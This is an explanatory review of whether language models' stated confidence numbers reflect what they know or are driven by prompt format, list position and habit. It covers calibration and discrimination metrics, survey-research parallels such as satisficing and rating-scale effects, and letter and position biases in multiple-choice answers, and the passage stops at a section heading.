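# Do language models' stated confidence numbers reflect knowledge, or list position and prompt format?

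## Confidence reports and how their quality is measured

A user asks a language model (a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece) which chemical element has atomic number 74, and how confident it is in its answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The model correctly answers "tungsten" and gives its confidence as 95. The user then asks where an obscure composer was born. The model names the wrong town and again gives its confidence as 95.

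A model's *stated confidence* is the number or label it gives when someone asks how likely its answer is to be correct. Papers mostly call it verbalized or verbal confidence. People use it to decide which answers to check, and software can use it to decide when to hand a question to a person or a stronger model.

Research on these numbers is only a few years old. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own proposed answer and measured the probability it gave to that answer being true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to write out its confidence in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence numbers chat assistants wrote often matched their accuracy better than the frequencies of their sampled answers did.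 Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that most of the numbers fell between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of 5.

### What the 95 could be

The natural reading of a stated confidence of 95 is that the model estimated how good its answer was while producing it, and then reported that estimate. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) supports this reading. It found that a representation of confidence formed while the model was still answering, before any request for a rating, and that the model later used this representation to produce the number. The representation carried information beyond the probabilities of the answer's own words. However, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that the number follows the model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is true.

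The 95 could also be a default that the model tends to give to this kind of request, whatever the question. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers got the same few high values as right ones. They call this starting distribution the model's "confidence prior". Smaller chat models seem to do even worse. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

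A mixture of the two accounts fits this evidence better than either alone. If a default puts the number in a narrow band near the top of the scale, and a weak signal about the answer shifts it within that band, nearly all the numbers would be high, with slightly higher ones for right answers. Xiong and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in GPT-4. Across eight tasks, a right answer received a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 63 times in 100, counting ties as half, compared with the 50 expected from a default alone.

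Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that stated confidence mixes two questions: whether the model has an internal signal of its own uncertainty, and whether it puts that signal into words accurately. A poor confidence report, such as an unwarranted 95, can come from either failure, so it doesn't show whether the model has such a signal.

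### How a model generates the number, and two other measures

Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule either takes the most probable one or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text and the process repeats. The model generates a stated confidence number, such as "95", in the same way as any other text.

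The confidence number a model prints is one outcome of a probability distribution. If "95" has probability 0.5 and "90" has 0.3, the user might see only "95" on one try and only "90" on the next. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examined the whole distribution by reading the model's probability for each of the 101 replies from "0%" to "100%". This distribution can be very lopsided. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), which used a numeric scale where 5 meant certain, the model answered "5" in 80% of the cases where it should have been uncertain, and most of the probability lay on that one token.

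Note that the 0.5 in this example is the probability of the characters "95" appearing. It is not the probability that tungsten is the right element, and it is not 95% either. *Token probability* means the probability the model assigns to a piece of text when generating it, and researchers often use the token probability of the *answer* as a measure of certainty in its own right. For an answer of several tokens, they multiply the steps together:

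p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Long answers get small products for no better reason than their length, so researchers often take an average per token instead.

This works well when the answer is a single letter from a list of options. It works less well for free text, because the model assigns the probability to a particular wording. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" give the same answer but split the probability between them. Lin and colleagues say these probabilities express uncertainty about how to word a claim, not about the claim itself. Xiong and colleagues give the opposite case. Each word in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" follows naturally from the ones before, but the sentence is false. One way around the problem is a method Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). They show the model the question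 and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and take the probability of the token "True".

*Sampling agreement* can be measured without access to probabilities. The experimenter asks the same question several times, with some randomness in token selection, and counts the share of answers that agree. If seven of ten replies are "tungsten", the sampling agreement for tungsten is 0.7. Free text is again a complication, because a person or program has to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. Ten samples also take about ten times as much computation as one. The method assumes that a model's answers agree when they are correct and vary when they are not, but a model with a firm misconception will repeat it ten times out of ten. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, add that the method only applies where the model generates the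 answer, so it cannot rate a statement that somebody else supplies.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested whether these measures reflect one underlying quantity in five small Qwen2.5 models. They found that raw stated confidence had almost no correlation with sampling agreement or with the output of a classifier trained on the models' internal states.

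### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers at that confidence level that are correct. When a calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right 70% of the time. Calibration describes a group of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers.

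The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10, 10 to 20 and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is a perfect score. The score depends somewhat on how answers are binned by confidence. Some papers use bins of equal width and others put an equal number of answers in each, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

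The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and confidence assigned at random gives 0.5 on average. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, adding the same amount to all of them does not change it.

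A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. Suppose a model always reports a confidence of 80 and gets 80 of 100 questions right. All its answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so its ECE is 0. But all 1,600 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its confidence reports can't help a user tell which 20 answers to distrust.

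A second model has the same 80 right answers but reports different confidence numbers. It gives 80 of its answers a confidence of 95%, and 76 of those are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 20%, and 4 of those are right. Its ECE is also 0, because its confidence matches the share of right answers in each group. But its AUROC is 0.875, and a user who rechecks only the 20 low-confidence answers will catch 16 of the 20 errors.

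Real models can behave like the always-80 model. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through grade-school arithmetic problems, and it gave 100% confidence for every answer. It was right 93.6% of the time, so its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training for calibration can have the same result. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for confidence that matched its correctness, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model only shifted its stated confidence among a few values it used often. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), a Llama model had nearly the same ECE for stated confidence (0.170) as for P(True) (0.161), but P(True) was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.673 compared with 0.510 for stated confidence.

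Several open models in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) showed the reverse, combining high ECE with strong discrimination. Stated confidence can also be informative in some conditions and not in others. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence in mathematics had an AUROC of 0.500 when the model stated it before solving the problem and 0.791 when it did so afterwards.

A predictor can also achieve a high AUROC without assessing individual answers. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions of varying difficulty and tested a predictor that used each question's difficulty but not the answer. It had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. A high AUROC over a mixed set of questions may therefore show only that the model can tell hard questions from easy ones, which is a more limited kind of knowledge than knowing whether a particular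 answer is right.

Developers seldom publish either measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared difference between the confidence, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. The main advantage of the Brier score is that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. ECE lacks this property, as the always-80 model shows.

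Weather forecasters have long split the score into parts. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, credits the split to Murphy in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between each confidence value and the accuracy at that value. It measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each confidence value and the overall accuracy, so it is higher when accuracy differs more from one confidence value to another. *Uncertainty* is the overall accuracy times one minus the overall accuracy, so it depends only on how often the model is right. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) expresses this in terms of variance, with uncertainty as the total variance of the outcomes and resolution as the part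 the forecasts account for.

The always-80 model has reliability 0, resolution 0 and uncertainty 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its Brier score is 0.16. The second model has the same reliability and uncertainty, but a resolution of 0.09, which brings its score down to 0.07.

Overconfidence about one kind of event can outweigh the benefit of a forecaster's resolution. Siegert constructs a forecaster who meets six kinds of event equally often, with true chances from 5% to 55%. The forecaster gives the exact chance for five of them but says 100% for the sixth, whose true chance is 55%. That error worsens the score by 0.034 through poor reliability, while resolution improves it by only 0.029, so someone who always said 30%, the overall average, would score better.

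Ghosh and colleagues applied the split to 842 questions that each had several measures. They converted five verbal labels of stated confidence to probabilities and calibrated them, so the figures do not apply to raw numbers like 95.

| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

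Stated confidence has a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than sampling agreement because it stays close to the average accuracy of 28%. Sampling agreement has twice the resolution, which more than offsets its worse calibration.

### Level shifts and rank changes

A *format effect* is a change in stated confidence caused by the form of the request while the question and answer stay the same. Different formats do disagree, and what a disagreement costs depends on whether it disturbs the order of the questions. A *level shift* moves all confidence values up or down and keeps their order across questions. A *rank change* alters which questions receive higher confidence than others. Suppose a model answers three questions, and an experimenter asks for its confidence in three ways:

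| Question | Original request | Request causing a level shift | Request causing a rank change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 50 |

The level shift looks like the bigger change because it lowers every number by 20. The rank change leaves the average at 70, so a researcher who compared only averages would miss it.

But the level shift is easy to correct. The developer collects questions with known answers, asks them using the new request, and records how often the model is right at each confidence value. If answers marked 70 are right 90% of the time, the developer reads 70 as 90. Temperature scaling, a common method, makes this correction with a single fitted parameter that stretches or compresses all the confidences. These corrections don't change the order of the confidences, so discrimination stays the same.

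An upward shift can turn 90, 95 and 100 all into 100, the top of the scale, and no later adjustment can separate them. This is a practical concern in the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, where 13,121 of 15,000 replies on a 0-to-100 scale were already 90 or higher. A correction that works on average can also fail for some kinds of question. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives an example from models that choose among fixed options and return a probability, rather than stating a confidence. One model had an ECE of 0.045 across all its Portuguese requests and 0.312 on those about dates and times, though some of that gap comes from the small number of date and time requests.

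A correction based only on the stated number cannot undo a rank change when nothing shows which answers were affected. Suppose the original request gave 90 to half of a thousand questions and 70 to the other half, and was calibrated on both. The new request swaps the two values for half the questions in each group. Now 80% of the answers marked 90 are right, and so are 80% of those marked 70. The correction will therefore map both values to 80, giving the same result as a model that always answers 80, with an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

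## What survey research found about order, effort and rating scales

Survey researchers were studying how question format affects people's answers decades before anyone asked language models for confidence numbers. Their basic tool is the *split-ballot experiment*, which randomly assigns people to different forms of a question. Any difference in answers beyond chance comes from the form. Survey researchers also have a theory of when form matters most, and its predictions can be tested in language models. Most of this work concerns opinions and choices, though, and only the research on probability questions comes close to studying confidence.

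### Satisficing

Answering a survey question carefully takes four steps. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) described them for questions about attitudes. The respondent works out what the question is about, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, combines them into a judgment, and fits that judgment to the available answers. Suppose an interviewer asks someone how likely they are to move house within a year. The respondent has to decide what counts as moving, recall the lease and the new job, weigh them, and turn the result into a number.

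People often do less than this. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick based a theory of survey answers on *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for settling for a solution that is good enough. In *weak satisficing* the respondent goes through all four steps, but sloppily. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) explain in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* that such a person looks mainly for reasons in favour of an option and stops at the first acceptable one. In *strong satisficing* the respondent skips retrieval and judgment and gives an answer such as "don't know", a random choice, or the same rating for every item in a list.

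Some survey respondents give every item the same rating, much like a model that answers 95 to everything. Krosnick and Duane Alwin studied this habit in a 1987 report, *Satisficing*, and concluded that it can badly distort correlations calculated from the ratings.

Satisficing is more likely when a question is difficult or when the respondent has low ability or low motivation. Difficulty can arise at any of the four steps, for instance because the wording is convoluted, the relevant memory is faint, the respondent's beliefs conflict, or no answer option fits those beliefs. Ability includes practice at this kind of thinking. Motivation depends on how much the respondent cares about the subject, and it tends to fall as a questionnaire goes on.

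### Order in written and spoken lists

The theory predicts opposite order effects for written and spoken lists. Someone reading a list usually starts at the top and thinks most about the early options. If they are looking for reasons to choose an option, they may settle on an acceptable one near the top before giving the others much attention. This produces *primacy*, a preference for options near the start. In a spoken list, each new option interrupts thought about the one before, so respondents only get time to think after the last option, which is also the freshest in memory. Settling for an acceptable option then produces *recency*, a preference for options near the end.

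Krosnick and Alwin (1987) tested the prediction for written lists in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, using the 1984 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Interviewers showed 905 people a card listing 13 qualities in a child and asked which three were the most desirable. Another 446 people saw the same list in reverse order. The table gives the share who chose each of five qualities as one of their three.

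| Quality | Place in standard list | Standard order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1st | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3rd | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5th | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Is considerate of others | 11th | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13th | 6.5% | 16.4% |

Honesty lost 17 percentage points when it moved towards the bottom of the card, but it was still the most popular quality. Good manners dropped from fifth place to eleventh. So both people's preferences and the order of the card affected their choices, and order had the most effect on qualities with only middling support. When the interviewers then asked for the three *least* important qualities, order made almost no difference. Krosnick and Alwin suggest this was because people knew the list by then and had three fewer options to consider.

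The theory also predicts larger effects among people who find the task harder. Krosnick and Alwin compared people with no more than a high school education and a low vocabulary score with people who had some college education and a high score. All six qualities at the two ends of the list showed a significant order effect in the first group, but only one did in the second. Group size explains part of that difference, but the effects were also clearly larger in the first group for four of the six qualities. Assignment to the two lists was not fully random, and people who saw the standard order had more education. Krosnick and Alwin think this made the order effect look smaller than it was.

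In a further analysis, answers to this question mostly reflected a single underlying value, ranging from self-direction to conformity. Each quality reflected that value equally well in both versions of the list. But answers about qualities near the top varied more for reasons unrelated to the value, perhaps because some people favoured early items and others did not. The estimated correlation between the value and income went from −0.27 in the standard order to −0.46 in the reversed order, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Researchers could still measure people's values with either order, but the order could affect their conclusions about which groups held those values.

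Holbrook and colleagues analysed 548 experiments on spoken questions with two answer options, from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. Respondents significantly favoured the last option (recency) in 19.2% of the experiments and the first (primacy) in only 1.8%. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points from coming last. This is a small effect, and most experiments showed no significant preference for either position. The recency effect was stronger when the question was harder to understand, when the options were full sentences, and when the respondent had already answered many questions. The last of these is what one would expect if people get tired.

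### How the numbers on a scale change its meaning

The format of a rating scale also affects answers, and effort explains this effect less well. In an experiment reported in *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991), interviewers asked 1,032 German adults to rate how successful they had been in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The points were numbered 0 to 10 for some people and −5 to +5 for the others. One of the six lowest points was chosen by 34% of those using the 0 to 10 scale, compared with 13% of those using the −5 to +5 scale. With both scales converted to 0 to 10, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3 respectively.

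The researchers favor the explanation that people use the numbers to work out what the label means. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success next to a 0 but outright failure next to a −5, and fewer people think failure describes them. Embarrassment about giving oneself a negative number seems less likely to explain the effect, because when 101 students rated either themselves or their parents, changing the numbers had a similar effect on both sets of ratings.

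To test this, they had 22 students draw conclusions about someone else from that person's ratings. When the person had rated their satisfaction with their health as −4 on the scale from −5 to +5, students guessed 2.2 visits to the doctor in the past month. When the rating was 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, which is the same position, they guessed 1.0. Embarrassment can hardly explain this difference, because the students were judging a stranger's health. A follow-up, *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (1994), found the same upward shift in ratings of politicians by mail and by telephone, so the numbers have this effect even when people can't see the scale.

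A confidence scale can cause the same confusion. A 0 could mean "I have no idea" or "this answer is certainly wrong", and these are different claims for a question with four options, because a guess is right 25% of the time. A respondent can therefore give different numbers in response to two requests even though their uncertainty hasn't changed. The German experiments can't show whether the scale only shifts the overall level of answers, because each person used one scale. Comparing individuals would require asking the same person twice, and people remember their first answer. This comparison is much easier with a model, which can answer each version in a separate conversation with no memory of the other.

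The number of points on a rating scale matters less than one might think. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects of a shop or restaurant. Each person used eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The table shows how closely the ratings correlated between the two rounds and with an overall rating of the same business.

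| Points on the scale | Correlation between rounds | Correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Reliability rose as scales lengthened to about seven points, then leveled off. The 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than the scales with eight or nine points, though people wrote in a number on it instead of circling one. None of the differences in the last column were significant. The overall rating was itself a number from 0 to 100 in the same questionnaire, so that column is little evidence of accuracy against any outside measure. Earlier studies had disagreed about the best number of points, and some found that it hardly mattered. Still, these results give little reason to think that people offered 101 values can distinguish 101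 levels.

### Rounding, and 50 as "I don't know"

When surveys ask people for the chance of a future event, most answers are round numbers. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence of rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey of older people, and some respondents rounded much more than others. They propose using all of a person's answers to work out how that person rounds, then treating each answer as a range. For example, a 50 might mean anything from 25 to 75 if the person only ever answers 0, 50 or 100, but a much narrower range if they also give answers like 48 and 53.

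Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, followed the same survey from 2002 to 2014 and found that people's rounding patterns changed little from one wave to the next. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, perhaps because the difference between 1% and 3% matters more to them than the difference between 51% and 53%. Only about 5% did the opposite. People also chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5, presumably because they think in quarters.

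However, people may give identical answers even when they answer carefully. In *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use*, many respondents were certain about whether they would visit a dentist or a hospital in the next year. People often book such visits well ahead or go on a regular schedule, so certainty can be the right answer. A model can likewise be right to give 100% confidence for simple sums. To tell habit from knowledge, researchers need to check whether it still gives 100% when certainty isn't warranted.

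Surveys that asked about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, found far more answers of 50 than seemed reasonable. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) traced this to the open-ended question. People who had no idea thought "fifty-fifty" and wrote 50, without meaning that the event would happen half the time. When the researchers offered a scale with explicit options, the excess of 50s disappeared. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) proposed ways to redistribute the surplus 50s, because an analyst who takes them literally will overestimate small risks.

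This is the closest human parallel to a misleading stated confidence. The number comes from a phrase people use when they have no better answer, and it disappears when the format changes. But people without an answer tend to choose the middle of the scale, while the figures from Xiong and colleagues showed that models mostly stay near the top, so any stock answer models have for "I don't know" is probably different.

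### How far the theory applies to models

Satisficing in the original sense assumes that people save effort, and that part of the theory doesn't transfer to language models. A model doesn't get bored or have other things to do, and it does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether the question is easy or hard. Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and they may write more for some questions than for others, but nothing suggests that they cut it short because the questionnaire is long.

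Habit can also produce similar behaviour. When a question gives a model little information, tokens that are common in that kind of context can determine the answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) describes early evidence from a 2021 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who gave models a few worked examples followed by a new text to classify. The models favoured labels that appeared often or late in the examples, and words that are common in general. To measure these preferences, the researchers gave the models an input with no content and recorded their answers.

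A simple way to write the idea down is to multiply two factors:

weight of a number = habit × fit with the question

Suppose habit makes "95" six times as likely as "60" before the question has any influence. If the question then favours 60 by a factor of two, 95 is still three times as likely, and a model that always picks the most probable token prints 95. The printed number changes only if the question favours 60 by a factor of more than six. Real models may not combine the two factors this neatly, but the example shows how uncertainty could shift a model's probabilities while the model still prints the same number for a hundred questions in a row.

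The habit account and the satisficing account agree on some predictions and part ways on others:

| Change | Satisficing | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| A harder question | Stronger format effects | Stronger format effects |
| A less able respondent or model | Stronger format effects | Stronger format effects, if it has less relevant knowledge |
| Many earlier questions | Stronger format effects | No change if each question starts a new conversation |
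| An appeal to concentrate | Weaker format effects | A change in either direction, because the appeal is part of the prompt |
| A question with no content | Any easy answer, such as "don't know" or 50 | Whatever is common in that context |

Question difficulty is therefore a poor test, because stronger format effects on hard questions would fit both accounts equally well. Krosnick and Alwin suggest warning respondents that a question is difficult and needs extra attention, in the hope of getting more careful answers. With a model, the warning adds words like "difficult" to the prompt, and those words could lower its stated confidence even on easy questions. This format effect would be easy to mistake for better judgment.

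The survey findings on list order do not fully apply to models either. People tend to favor early options on written cards, but Zhao's group found that models, which also receive lists as text, had a preference for late labels, among other biases. Written and spoken lists affect people differently because of how attention and memory work over time, and there is no strong reason for a model to follow either pattern.

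### What happened when researchers gave models survey questions

In an early direct comparison of models with people, Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) put 2,578 pairs of questions to nine models. The questions in each pair differed in ways known to affect people's answers, such as the order of the options. According to Hasan and colleagues, the models mostly did not show the human patterns. Training on human feedback made them less sensitive to the changes that bias people, but more sensitive to other changes. The models included the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. It still showed that a model can be very sensitive to wording without responding to it as people do.

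One pattern they tested was *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. According to satisficing theory, this happens because some people look only for reasons why a statement might be true, and they usually find one. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for the effect in people. Braun also criticises the earlier test, which turned neutral questions into ones like "wouldn't you say you are more of a sharer of news?" It isn't always clear what a "yes" to such a question means.

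Braun's own experiment used classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. In the neutral version, a model chose between two options, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. Each request was a separate conversation. On the 3,394 English items, all five models rejected the first option more often when asked a plain yes-or-no question than in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models have a bias towards answering "no", regardless of what "no" implies.

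The counts for the agree and disagree questions complicate that conclusion. A consistent model would answer "no" to exactly one of the two questions, so half of its answers would be "no". The last column gives the actual share of "no" answers, calculated from Braun's counts.

| Model | Second option, neutral question | "No", yes-or-no question | Share of "no", agree and disagree questions together |
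|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 51% |

Four of the five models answered "no" on fewer than half the items. Llama 3.1 8B must have said "yes" to both agreeing and disagreeing on at least 889 items, which looks more like acquiescence than its opposite. Braun reached a different result for the disagree question by comparing its "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen the *second* option in the neutral version. But "no, I don't disagree" amounts to choosing the first option, and all five models said "no" less often than they had chosen that option. The models may have become more reluctant to accept a statement, or they may have handled "disagree" badly. The results clearly show a large effect of wording, but they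 don't establish a general preference for the word "no".

In these results, more capable models were also not much less sensitive to question wording. Changing the neutral question to a yes-or-no question added 912 rejections for the smallest Llama model and 880 for the far more capable GPT-4o. In German and Polish, the same change increased rejections for some models and reduced them for others.

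Hasan and colleagues tested 29 more recent models, most of them open, on 14,320 short inference questions about words like "probably" and "might". One example is whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They scored each model separately on questions where "yes" was correct and questions where "no" was correct, and kept the lower score, so a model that always said "yes" would get 0. Only 9 of the 29 did better than chance. Some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions that had the same meaning and differed only in their use of negation.

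These experiments all measured answers, not stated confidence. They apply most directly to P(True), the method in which a model judges whether a proposed answer is true. A tendency to say "yes" would raise that probability for right and wrong answers alike. This would shift the overall level of the probabilities if it affected every question equally, and could also change their ranking if some wordings triggered it more than others.

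Hasan and colleagues also discuss a more encouraging result for numbers. In 2026, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills asked GPT-5 for numeric probabilities and concluded that its judgments fit together as if they came from one consistent internal model. However, they used a single fixed prompt, so a different scale or wording might have produced different numbers that were just as consistent with each other.

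## How position in a list affects answers and ratings

Three kinds of list can affect a model's stated confidence: the options it picks an answer from, the labels it picks a confidence level from (such as "unsure", "fairly sure" and "certain"), and the questions themselves, when a user puts several in one prompt.

The list of confidence labels is normally the same for every question, so a preference for the last label would push all the confidence reports in the same direction, which is roughly a level shift. The position of the model's answer among the options varies from question to question, and each question in a batch has a different position. A preference for certain positions could therefore raise confidence on some questions and lower it on others, which is a rank change. The common request for a number from 0 to 100 has no list of labels, so only the positions of the answer and the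 question can affect it.

### Letters and slots

Most multiple-choice prompts put A first and D last, so a model that picks D too often may favour either the letter itself or the last position ("slot") in the list. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D for 22 of 50 questions, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly across the letters.

Shuffling the option texts can't show whether a model prefers a letter or a slot, because D still labels the last slot after every shuffle. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four places and found that some models avoided D, but this design couldn't show whether they avoided the letter or the slot. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change which letter goes with which slot, for example by labelling the list D, C, B, A from top to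 bottom. A model that prefers the letter D would then favour the top option, while a model that prefers the last slot would still favour the bottom one.

Language models can favor certain answer letters as well as certain positions in a list. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that letters mattered more in the models they tested. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report in *GYROval* that moving the letters to other slots changed little, while removing them reduced the bias a lot. With the letters removed, the standard deviation in accuracy across positions of the correct answer fell from 5.5 to 1.0 percentage points for GPT-3.5, but only from 28.7 to 13.7 for the small model Falcon-7B-Instruct, so letters can't be the whole explanation for Falcon's bias.

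Position seems to matter more in longer lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose early candidates more often as a numbered list grew, even when the numbers ran in descending order.

One reason both preferences can exist is that choosing an option and naming its letter seem to be separate steps. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt found that they could read the position of the winning option from a model's internal states before the model tied that option to a letter. A bias could enter at either step. Models may also favour early slots because of their structure. Language models usually process each word using only the words before it, and a theoretical analysis described by MIT News suggests that this biases them towards the start of the input. Some models favour the end, so this can't be the only influence.

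### Separating the prior from the content

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a method called PriDe, which treats a model's choice as the product of two factors:

probability of an option ∝ prior for its letter × probability based on its content

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The formula applies the same idea of multiplying habit by fit with the question to answer letters.

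Suppose a question has two options, tungsten and tantalum. Based on content alone, the model would give tungsten a probability of 0.6 and tantalum 0.4. Its prior over the option labels is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

| Order | Weight of tungsten | Weight of tantalum | Probability of tungsten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten first | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Tungsten second | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.39 |

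The model answers "tungsten" in one order and "tantalum" in the other. The average of the two probabilities is 0.58, slightly below the content probability of 0.6. Averaging the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), gives exactly 0.6 because the prior adds 0.85 to the log-odds in one order and subtracts 0.85 in the other, so it cancels. The log-odds are 1.25 and −0.44, and their average, 0.41, converts back to a probability of 0.6.

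Someone who sees only the chosen answers can't do this calculation, because each order gives only one vote. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that a single average over orders recovers a model's preference only if that preference is strong enough compared with the position bias. Here the content probability would have to exceed 0.7. At 0.9, the model would give the better answer a probability of 0.95 when it is listed first and 0.79 when it is listed second, and would choose it both times.

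PriDe estimates the letter prior from a few questions shown in several orders, then divides it out of the answers to the rest (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026, *One Bias Score, Two Factors*). This avoids asking every question in every order, but it assumes that the prior is about the same for all questions. If the letters always run from A to D, the estimated prior also includes any preference for positions in the list.

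The example also shows how position can distort confidence measured by token probability. Suppose the better answer to a second question has a content probability of 0.7 but is listed second. The prior reduces its token probability to 0.5. Tungsten has a lower content probability, but its token probability is 0.78 when it is listed first, so position reverses the confidence ranking of the two questions.

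In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested a very small Qwen model whose weights they had compressed to 4 bits. They asked it which items would be most useful at home in a power failure, listing the options in four different orders. The model chose slot A every time, whether it contained flashlights or hats and sunscreen. But when they averaged each option's probability over the four orders, flashlights had the highest average, 0.38, and the next option had 0.24. Over 1,200 questions, averaging reduced the ECE of the token probabilities from 0.33 to 0.09. Accuracy also rose by 12.6 percentage points, so part of the improvement in calibration came from better answers. The effect is unusually large because the compression had damaged the model.

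### Giving every option the same text

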